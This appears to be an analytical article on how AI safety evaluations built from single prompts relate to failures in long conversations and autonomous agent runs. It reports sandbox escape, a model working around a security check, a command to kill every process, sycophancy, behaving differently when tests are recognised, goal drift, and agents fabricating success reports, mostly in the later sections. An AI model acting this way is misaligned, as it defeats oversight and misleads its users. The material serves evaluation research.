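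Exact repetition wastes effort when solving a problem, but it may reassure someone trying to contain an agent, because a block that stopped an action once will usually stop it again. An agent that varies its approach has a new chance of getting past the block with each attempt.

### More chances or changed chances

Longer runs fail more often partly because they offer more chances to fail. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of a bad outcome and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one bad outcome in 500 attempts is

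1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A single-prompt suite can in principle predict this 63% failure rate if its prompts resemble the attempts and there are enough of them to estimate a rate as low as 0.2%. Finding that 63% of long runs go wrong, compared with 0.2% of single prompts, therefore does not by itself show that earlier steps affect later ones.

As the comparison of systems A and B showed, the suite can't predict what happens if the rate changes during the run.

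| Chance of a bad outcome per attempt | At least one in 500 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Falls steadily from 0.2% to zero | 39% |
| Stays at 0.2% | 63% |
| Rises steadily from 0.2% to 1.2% | 97% |

Much of the dispute over single-prompt suites comes from confusing failures that add up because a run has more steps with failures that depend on earlier steps. Some people point to the high failure rate of long runs, but this may only reflect more chances to fail. Others reply that compounding a per-step failure rate explains it, which assumes that the rate stays constant across steps when that is what the dispute is about.

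The chance of failure also depends on how much the attempts differ. Suppose that 0.2% of requests fail every time and the rest never fail. An agent that handles 500 different requests, drawn at random, has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If it repeats one randomly chosen request 500 times, the chance is 0.2%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about attempts to break a model's safeguards, where the cumulative success rate depends on whether the attempts are near-duplicates, independent variations or attacks that adapt to earlier replies.

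*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which assuming that attempts are independent overstates an agent's success rate. A company reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts that remained in the agent's context, and proposes a model in which the success rate drops to 11.3% for attempts after the first.

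But the formula's error was even larger for two other agents that started afresh each time. It predicted that one of them, USEagent, would solve 86.7% of tasks within five attempts, but USEagent solved 49.5%. Yang attributes those gaps to some tasks being much harder than others, which could also explain the first agent's shortfall. His model's close fit isn't evidence against this explanation, because he chose the 11.3% to reproduce the 81.2%. To measure the effect of history, an evaluator has to run the separate attempts instead of calculating their expected results.

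### The same number of responses, separately and in sequence

A fair comparison between separate prompts and a long run uses the same number of responses from each. In one condition, the model gives each response in a fresh context. In the other, it gives them in one sequence, with its earlier responses in the context. The model, tasks, settings and grading should be the same in both. Since the model has the same number of chances to fail in each condition, a consistent difference has to come from something in the sequence. If there is no difference, the extra failures in long runs can be attributed to the extra chances to fail.

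Besides the model's own responses, the sequence may contain new information, such as an error message or a hint from the user. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of history has to leave that information out or supply it in both conditions.

Gu and colleagues came close to this design. They asked models for up to eight answers in a row to mathematics and programming problems, sometimes prompting only with "Please re-answer," and compared these with the same number of separate answers. The separate answers were generally better, and in mathematics the gap remained even when an ideal judge picked the best answer from each set. The results with unrelated code had already suggested that length wasn't the main reason. Later answers closely resembled earlier ones, and the models did less reasoning before giving them. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers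 to a problem whose answer is 735.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-20B. Its accuracy fell as it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but rose when they took a majority vote over separate ones. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) kept the total number of attempts to fix a program the same but erased the conversation history partway through. They report that a well-timed fresh start can restore some of a model's ability to find a fix. The models they tested are now old. They also found that success drops off within two or three attempts, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation history, because the easier programs are fixed first and the harder ones remain.

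Other studies found that models did better with sequential attempts than with separate ones. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five separate attempts with up to five in sequence, with feedback after each failure. On one test of specialist reasoning, the best model solved 50% of tasks in sequence, while no model solved more than about 14% with separate attempts. In *SpecMind* (2026), models write formal statements of what a program should do. With a limit of 12 attempts, two multi-turn methods reached 98.7% and 99.4% correctness, compared with 84.9% for independent queries.

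These gains don't contradict Gu and colleagues, because feedback can give the model information that separate attempts lack. In some of Yen and colleagues' experiments, the feedback came from a critic that had access to the grading criteria. Even just telling the model that its answer is wrong can help. *ReAPO* (2026) gave a small model a second attempt after telling it whether the first had passed. Separate attempts did slightly better when the model had only a few, but when it had many, the paired attempts matched the success rate of 2,048 separate ones with about 40% fewer responses.

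Most of these studies measure whether a model eventually finds a good answer, while a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether it ever produces a bad one. If a model tends to repeat itself, a wrong first answer makes it less likely to reach the right one, but a safe first answer may also make a later harmful one less likely. The results on mathematics and programming therefore establish that earlier steps can change the probability of later outcomes, but not that they make harmful behaviour more likely. To test that, an evaluator would need to count harmful actions in, say, 500 separate responses and in runs totalling 500 responses, using the same kinds of request in both.

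## Single prompts and conversations compared

Few researchers compare equal numbers of responses given separately and in sequence. Most test the same models on single prompts and on conversations, often with different tasks or grading, then compare the scores.

### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the same tasks as single prompts and as conversations. They took instructions from single-prompt benchmarks and split each one into short pieces that together contained the same information. One instruction was a school maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

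A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rewording it to sound natural. The tested model was not told that the information would arrive gradually. It could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the simulated user had no pieces left to reveal.

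The experiments covered 15 models, six kinds of task (including Python functions and database queries) and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces, a fall of about 28%. The paper's abstract gives an average fall of 39%. That figure may be an average of each model's percentage fall on each task, which would give more weight to cases where the starting score was low.

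Splitting an instruction means rewriting it, which could lose or blur some of the information. To test whether this caused the fall in performance, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list and told the model to take every point into account. The models did nearly as well with the list as with the original instruction, so most of the fall came from receiving the information over several turns rather than from the rewriting.

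The conversation test was more lenient in that a model could attempt an answer at every turn and needed only one correct attempt, whereas the single prompt allowed only one attempt. Scores still fell, even in conversations of two turns, so a long context can't be the main cause.

To find out what kind of fall this was, the researchers ran each instruction many times and calculated two quantities from the scores:

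aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model summarises the same document many times, and its scores have a 90th percentile of 80 and a 10th percentile of 45. Its aptitude on that task is 80, and its unreliability is the difference, 35. Averaging each measure over all the instructions gives the model's overall figures.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same split instruction averaged 50 points. The models could often still do the task in conversation, but much less consistently. More capable models tended to be more reliable when given whole instructions, but in conversation all the models were very unreliable, whatever their aptitude.

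The simulated user may account for some of that inconsistency. The user's wording and the order of the pieces can differ between two conversations about the same task, while every run of a single prompt starts from identical text.

Laban and Hayashi attribute the failures to models writing long replies, proposing complete solutions too early, guessing at missing details and then relying on their earlier wrong answers. In the snowball problem, a model that is given the rate and the target but not the melting can work out an answer of three hours. Once it is told that eight snowballs melt every hour, the right answer becomes five hours, and the model has to abandon a solution already in its context.

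A suite of complete prompts can't reveal this failure, and many conversation tests can't either. Laban and Hayashi describe most earlier multi-turn tests as episodic, meaning that each turn sets a subtask that an evaluator could grade separately. The turns are related, but the model never has to combine information from several of them into one answer. Laban and Hayashi argue that such tests overestimate how well models do in conversation.

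The researchers acknowledge that their simulated conversations don't represent real ones. They suspect that performance falls further in real conversations, because their simulated user always ends up supplying everything the model needs and rarely wanders off the subject. But a real user who notices a wrong answer can also say so, while the simulated user only had to reveal the next piece of information. A manual check of several hundred conversations found errors by the simulated user or the automatic grading in under 5% of them, and errors that hurt the tested model in under 2%. The bigger limitation now is that the strongest models tested were from the generation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the fall may be quite different today.

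### Agents that look for their own evidence

A study of newer models, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the opposite pattern. It tested models on root-cause analysis, the work of finding which part of a large online service caused it to break. In each of 90 cases collected from public datasets, a model had to name the faulty component from records such as error logs and performance measurements, often choosing among dozens of candidates.

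The researchers compared the one-shot method with two agents that investigate in steps. In the one-shot method, a program selects the evidence and sends it to the model in a single prompt. The SQL agent queries the records as a database and can make up to 100 calls to the model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs its own analysis programs. The main score is the share of cases in which the first component named is a true cause.

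| Model | One-shot | SQL agent | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

Both agents beat the one-shot method on every model they ran on. To separate ability from consistency, Bi and colleagues adapted Laban and Hayashi's measures of aptitude and unreliability. They ran GPT-6 Luna three times on each case with each method. A case counted towards aptitude if at least one run solved it, and towards unreliability if some runs solved it and others didn't. The agents had higher aptitude, failing all three runs on 14–16% of cases, compared with 26% for the one-shot method. Unreliability was similar for all three methods, at 30–36% of cases.

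The difference in who controls the information helps reconcile the two studies. In Laban and Hayashi's comparison, the single prompt contains all the information, while the conversation provides some of it only in later turns. In root-cause analysis, the single prompt contains only what a program has selected, while an agent can use extra turns to look for more.

One case shows how working in steps can help. Other components could no longer reach an inventory service, but the service itself produced no errors. The SQL agent made 31 queries, tracing the problem from the component that was reporting errors back to the inventory service. One query failed, but the agent corrected it and still found the cause. The one-shot method also found the cause in all three runs of this case, because the program had happened to select the decisive log entry.

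More steps didn't always produce better results, though. Bi and colleagues also tested five published agents whose software sets parts of the investigation in advance. Averaged across three mid-tier models, these agents scored 16% to 53%, while the one-shot method scored 65%. Most of the agents called the model 35 to 50 times per case. In the inventory case, one agent followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it identified the wrong component as the cause. The researchers note that they haven't shown that the fixed procedures caused the lower scores. Showing this would require removing the procedures from an agent and testing it again.

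The unreliability that Laban and Hayashi found may also shrink as models improve. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Luna, the share of cases that the agents solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. This result covers one kind of task, and three runs is a small number for comparing a model's best and worst results.

### Three tests of conversations about self-harm

The fullest published comparison for harmful behaviour comes from Anthropic, which tested how its Claude models respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. The results, from late 2025, cover the same three models in each of three test designs.

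For the first, a single-prompt suite, Anthropic wrote three kinds of artificial messages. Some were from users clearly at risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods. Others were harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The rest were ambiguous, such as requests for fiction or indirect expressions of distress.

The second test used whole conversations in which the user gradually gave more context. The scenarios varied in severity and urgency. The grading covered whether Claude avoided giving dangerous information, asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided refusing too much.

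For the third, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and asked the newer models to continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and sometimes handled the situation badly. The new model received those replies as if they were its own, which makes it harder to change direction. Anthropic describes this as a test of whether a model can recover from the mistakes of a less aligned version of itself, so the score doesn't estimate how often the model would do well from the start of a conversation.

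| Appropriate responses | Single clear-risk prompts | Conversations | Continued recorded conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, scored 99.3% on the single clear-risk prompts, but Anthropic gave no figures for it on the other two tests. Of the four models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless single requests, and the other two refused none.

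On single prompts, only 1.5 percentage points separate the best and worst models in the table. The difference is 30 points in conversations and 55 in recorded ones. Scores near 100% leave little room for differences, which explains some of this, but the ratios between failure rates also grew. Opus 4.1 failed twice as often as Opus 4.5 on single prompts, about three times as often in conversations and about seven times as often in recorded ones. Someone comparing Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 only on single prompts would see no real difference and miss gaps of 8 points in conversations and 18 in recorded ones.

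The table doesn't show that conversation length caused the whole fall in scores across a row. The single-prompt figures cover only messages with a clear risk, while the conversations covered a range of severity. The criteria also differed, so a reply that lists three helplines and asks no questions might pass as a response to one alarming message but fail in a conversation test that checks for clarifying questions. Recorded conversations can also put a model in a position that it would never have reached by itself. Opus 4.5 did better on the recorded conversations than on the simulated ones, so scores don't simply fall as a test includes more history.

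None of the three designs tested the product that people use. Anthropic ran them without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website, to see the model's own tendencies. The website also has a separate classifier, a small model that scans conversations for signs of risk and triggers a banner listing helplines. The scores therefore don't measure how often a user in distress would get a poor response on the website, but they are still useful for comparing models.

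### When one bad reply fails the conversation

A year later, Anthropic returned to testing conversations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), which makes recommendations based on the company's own experience. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth.

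Business Standard describes an example in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions seems harmless, but together they suggest that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model, which lets the conversation develop differently each time. Anthropic then fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

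This rule makes the whole conversation the test run, which is sensible when one bad reply can do serious harm, but longer conversations then give the model more chances to fail. Suppose that Opus 4.5 had a 98.6% chance of responding appropriately at every turn, independently of the others. Its chance of a flawless conversation would fall to 86% after about 11 turns, since

0.986¹¹ ≈ 0.86.

So extra chances alone could in principle produce a fall as large as the one Anthropic measured for Opus 4.5. The calculation doesn't show that they did, because Anthropic didn't say how long its 2025 conversations were or whether it graded them by this rule.

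But the same reasoning can't easily explain the difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Their single-prompt scores were 98.6% and 98.7%, so if their failure rates stayed constant, their conversation scores would be nearly equal whatever the number of turns. With 15 turns, for example, they would be 81% and 82%, but the actual scores were 86% and 78%. Something besides the number of chances to fail must have separated the two models, perhaps the way they handled later turns, or the harder scenarios and broader grading.

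Settling that question would take a different kind of test. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends that developers distinguish observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular change altered that behaviour. Anthropic's three self-harm tests are observational. Laban and Hayashi's comparison is much closer to a causal test, because they kept the task the same and changed how the information arrived. A similar test for self-harm would present the same situations either in one message or over several, and judge both versions by the same criteria.

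Anthropic also warns against scoring safety by the share of requests that a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but leave a person in crisis without help. The problem affects both designs, but a conversation gives the evaluator more chances to see whether the model follows a refusal with something useful.

### Sycophancy in simulated and recorded conversations

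Anthropic's 2025 tests for sycophancy gave two very different results for the same models. One test used simulated conversations, in which a Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested. Another model then grades the transcript, and people check some of its judgements. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, where a lower score is better. They also did better on sycophancy than the other leading models of the time when Anthropic tested them with Petri, a publicly released version of the same tool.

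The results were much less reassuring when Anthropic asked the same three models to continue older recorded conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

These percentages can't be subtracted from the simulated results, because the simulated scores are relative to an earlier model and the recorded ones are shares of conversations. A model could be far less sycophantic than its predecessor in new conversations and still rarely contradict flattery already in its context. The recorded conversations were also a broad set that Anthropic hadn't limited to those with inappropriate replies. If some of them contained nothing to correct, the low percentages exaggerate the problem.

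Anthropic nevertheless accepted that all three models had significant room for improvement. It attributed the results to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. Its training of Haiku 4.5 had emphasised disagreeing with users, which testers sometimes found excessive, and it had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developer, and Anthropic didn't report testing it by varying the training.

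Opus 4.5 therefore had the best score for recovering from badly handled conversations about self-harm and the worst for recovering from sycophantic ones. This suggests that a model's ability to recover from a bad start depends on the kind of mistake. An evaluator who wants to know how a model copes with its own earlier mistakes has to test each kind.

Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned in its 2026 recommendations that AI judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. The last bias could have affected the comparison between Claude and its rivals if the judge was a Claude model. Long transcripts also give a judge more text in which to miss one bad reply.

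### Changed rankings and newer models

Some models fail less often in conversation than on single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a 2026 comparison of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% in conversation, but the rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models fell. The two tests also ranked the models differently.

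Single-prompt and conversation scores can also change differently from one version of a model to the next. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports test results, Anthropic says that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In conversation tests, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Someone who saw only the single-prompt results would have concluded that safety had declined.

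Newer models aren't always better at handling sensitive conversations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported some regressions in how they responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the standing instructions on its website. The large improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't show that later models improved further. Because standing instructions affect how a model responds, a test without them can give a different result from a test of the product, whether it uses single prompts or conversations.

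OpenAI's tests do not yet fully cover long interactions. *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that OpenAI used to check GPT-6.2 for failures such as getting around restrictions, misleading users and taking destructive actions. The company says it is actively working to extend these tests to longer interactions and more realistic research work.

Another weakness of simulated conversations is that the tested model may recognise the simulation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's analysis of its automated audits, the kind of test it used for sycophancy. Investigators with access to the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the result. The judge concluded that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts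 for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, these percentages measure how often awareness of the test mattered, but not how much it changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself, a habit it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

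A longer simulation probably gives a model more clues that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that increasingly capable models detect inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, and a conversation of dozens of exchanges has room for more of these than a single message. Any gap in results between single prompts and simulated conversations could therefore come partly from differences in how often the model recognises the test. OpenAI's results suggest that such tests can still help in choosing between models, because models that scored better in its test cases also tended to behave better in real use. The results give less reason to trust the exact failure rates measured in simulated conversations.

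## Failures found in long autonomous runs

In July 2026, OpenAI described failures found during internal use of a new model. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored use, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added safeguards.

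OpenAI's main example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which ask for a public submission on GitHub. To make the submission, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

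In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it changed its approach to get around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that each step of a run can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved, as with the eight £50 refunds.

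The new safeguards include a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The low-severity category included a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

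This is good evidence that OpenAI's existing tests missed some real failures, since a company has little reason to invent failures of its own safety testing. It gives little indication of how many they missed, because OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it observed or what share went wrong, and doesn't compare short and long versions of the same tests. OpenAI also doesn't mention any outside check of its findings.

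### Whether the tests were too short

OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of real runs. These are separate requirements, and the existing tests may have fallen short on either. The GitHub incident involved a real public website, a sandbox with a real weakness, and two conflicting sets of instructions. If none of the existing tests included such a conflict, they would have missed this failure no matter how long they ran.

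The speedrun was itself an internal evaluation, although it was meant to measure how well the model could train another model. So a test did expose the failure, once it ran long enough under realistic conditions. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether its safety tests were too short, too unrealistic or both.

How long a run needs to be also depends on what the evaluator grades. After ten minutes, the model might have been looking for a way out of the sandbox but not yet found one. An evaluator who checks only whether anything reached GitHub would pass that run, while one who counts the search itself as a failure would not need to wait an hour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that looking for a vulnerability isn't acceptable just because the model fails to find one. OpenAI says both that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and that they didn't manage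 to find vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether they looked for any.

OpenAI could measure the effect of run length by testing the same conflict in the same sandbox with time limits of, say, five minutes, one hour and ten hours. For each limit, it would count the runs in which the model tried to escape and those in which it succeeded. A rise in successes with longer limits would show that the shorter tests miss some escapes. The rise wouldn't show whether each attempt became more likely to succeed or the model just made more attempts, but the blocked attempt to retrieve private solutions suggests that the model sometimes learns from being blocked.

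### Longer tasks and later steps

Academic studies report the numbers that OpenAI left out, but a task with more steps is often harder in other ways too. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,925 test tasks built from customer-service tickets that a cloud computing business had resolved. A language model marked checkpoints, the turns at which the original support worker had to make a decision, such as whether to use a tool. The tested model answers the customer's recorded messages, and a judge compares its answers with the originals. When an answer doesn't match, the test continues only if the customer's next message would still make sense.

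GPT-5 resolved 45.8% of tickets with one checkpoint and 5.3% of those with five or more. The last column below gives the resolution rate calculated by assuming that it passes each checkpoint independently 45.8% of the time.

| Checkpoints in the ticket | Tickets resolved | Expected from a constant 45.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 4.4% |
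| 5 or more | 5.3% | 2.0% or less |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to small early errors that build up. But GPT-5 did better on the longer tickets than a constant failure rate would predict, so the extra chances to fail are more than enough to explain the decline. Earlier errors could still have done harm. The tickets in each row are different, and the model could sometimes skip a checkpoint by giving a later answer early, which could hide this harm.

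Grading errors may also build up. The judge's grades matched those of human experts on 91.5% of a sample of 141 answers. If its errors are independent, it will grade all four answers in a four-checkpoint ticket correctly about 70% of the time.

A longer context didn't seem to hurt GPT-5 on these tickets. When Yu and colleagues graded single responses, its success rate was 40.4% for inputs under 8,000 tokens and 44.8% for those over 16,000. They suggest the longer inputs contained more of the details needed to solve the problem.

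To test whether a step becomes harder because it comes later, researchers have to keep the step the same and change its position. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-total experiment, and accuracy per turn fell in later turns. They also report that earlier errors make later ones more likely in more realistic agent tests, including household tasks and online shopping.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also used steps of roughly equal difficulty. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links and 87% of chains of eight. If its failure rate per link had stayed the same, it would have completed about 76% of chains of sixteen, but it completed 13%. Extra chances to fail can't explain a drop this steep, although they could explain the drop in *CirrusBench*.

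In three other tasks, models had to carry out up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. Mittal gave the operations one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt. Success started lower with the single prompt than in the conversation with the full history, but fell at about the same rate. An evaluator could therefore have found this decline with single prompts if each contained enough operations. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, so the models got some benefit from the earlier turns.

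In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered. Mittal concludes that the failure rate rises during a run. But some of the drop may come from earlier errors carried forward, especially in a task where each edit builds on the last. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also small or old by now.

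### When errors begin and when they show

How long a test needs to be depends on when mistakes happen and how soon anyone could notice them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by coding agents built from seven models and three kinds of agent software. For each failed run, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then independently checked each failed run, with substantial agreement.

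In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent continued as if it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. Nothing revealed the problem until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

| Event in failed runs | Median step |
| --- | --- |
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Recovery no longer seen | about 12 |
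| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

A test that stopped at step 10 would therefore include more than half of the decisive errors, but a grader who waited for an error message would miss most of them. Graders with the full requirements might do better, though not by much if they had to judge before the run ended. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read partial runs and decide whether they had already failed beyond recovery. It caught 18% of the failures when given only the task's name and 29% when given the core requirements.

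The median could be this early even if early steps were no riskier than later ones. If every step carried a 10% risk of a decisive error, about half of runs would make their first one within seven steps, and those runs could not make their first one later. To estimate the risk at step 20, a researcher would have to look only at runs with no decisive error in the first 19 steps.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, and these recoveries took a median of five steps. An evaluator who failed an agent at its first mistake would therefore reject most of the successful runs. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually after it could no longer recover, so a grader can't rely on the agent's final report.

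*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) looks more closely at agents that didn't recover. One agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

In 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure became visible, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 34 runs, an agent responded to the trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty plan, and the agents often repeated the same mistake in a different form.

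Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample excluded any run in which an agent fully corrected its mistake and went on to succeed. Their results sound worse than those from Zhao and colleagues, but they can't show how often agents recover.

The finding that errors enter early also calls for some caution. More than half of the runs came from a system whose runs had a median length of nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is less than two steps in. Errors that early might well show up in a single-prompt test. A language model labelled the runs, and Wang and colleagues haven't yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators using the same instructions. Its labels for the decisive mistake were within one step of older human labels in 59% of cases.

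Some of the failures came from the software around the agents rather than the agents themselves. A text search that didn't depend on the model's labels found that 26 of 58 runs in one public collection had crashed when a content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Long runs also give such faults more chances to occur, and an evaluator who doesn't read the trajectories may mistake them for the model's failures.

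### Forgotten instructions and changed goals

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It reports that training the new model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer, but gives no figures. Mowshowitz thinks the model's goal of completing the task overrode its instructions. He doubts it simply forgot that it wasn't supposed to escape.

The two explanations need different tests. Repeating the rule just before the relevant step should help if the model has forgotten it, but should help less if the model remembers the rule and prioritizes finishing the task. In the second case, a short test that puts the rule and the task in conflict may be enough to show the problem.

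Some indirect evidence suggests that agents forget information during long runs. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that watches the one doing the task and reminds it of earlier information when that information seems likely to affect its next decision. The reminders improved success on two sets of long tasks, which suggests that the information had stopped influencing the agents. However, a timely reminder could also help an agent that had forgotten nothing. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples of such forgetting, including a web agent that stops enforcing an instruction to consider only new items.

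Other researchers have studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), all the agents drifted to some degree when they faced competing goals over long runs, some of which exceeded 100,000 tokens of context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, but faced pressure from news and messages to reduce emissions instead. The drift score ranged from 0, with the whole budget in shares that served the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it in shares that worked against that goal.

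Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs after step 30 and continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

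A model can look robust over 30 steps of its own work and still fail when it continues another model's work. This matters for any service that switches models partway through a job. As with Anthropic's recorded conversations, the result is weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it works alone.

In a related test, the agents had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch, most put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the existing ones, so the portfolio still reflected the old goal. An evaluator who read only their stated intentions would probably have passed them, because they had identified the new goal.

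Menon and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which the standing instructions set one goal and the user immediately asked for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions every time. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, even though it had drifted in several of the longer experiments, while some models that had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the user. The direct test therefore did not reliably predict which models would drift. Each stock-trading experiment used only ten sets of starting conditions, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

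### Simulated businesses

The longest runs in these studies are simulations of small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The individual tasks were easy, which makes the test useful for studying what happens when an agent has to keep doing them for a long time.

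Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. On average, its sales stopped for good on day 102, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped on day 8. These models are long out of date, so the amounts are weak evidence about current agents, but the trajectories show how a small mistake can end a long run.

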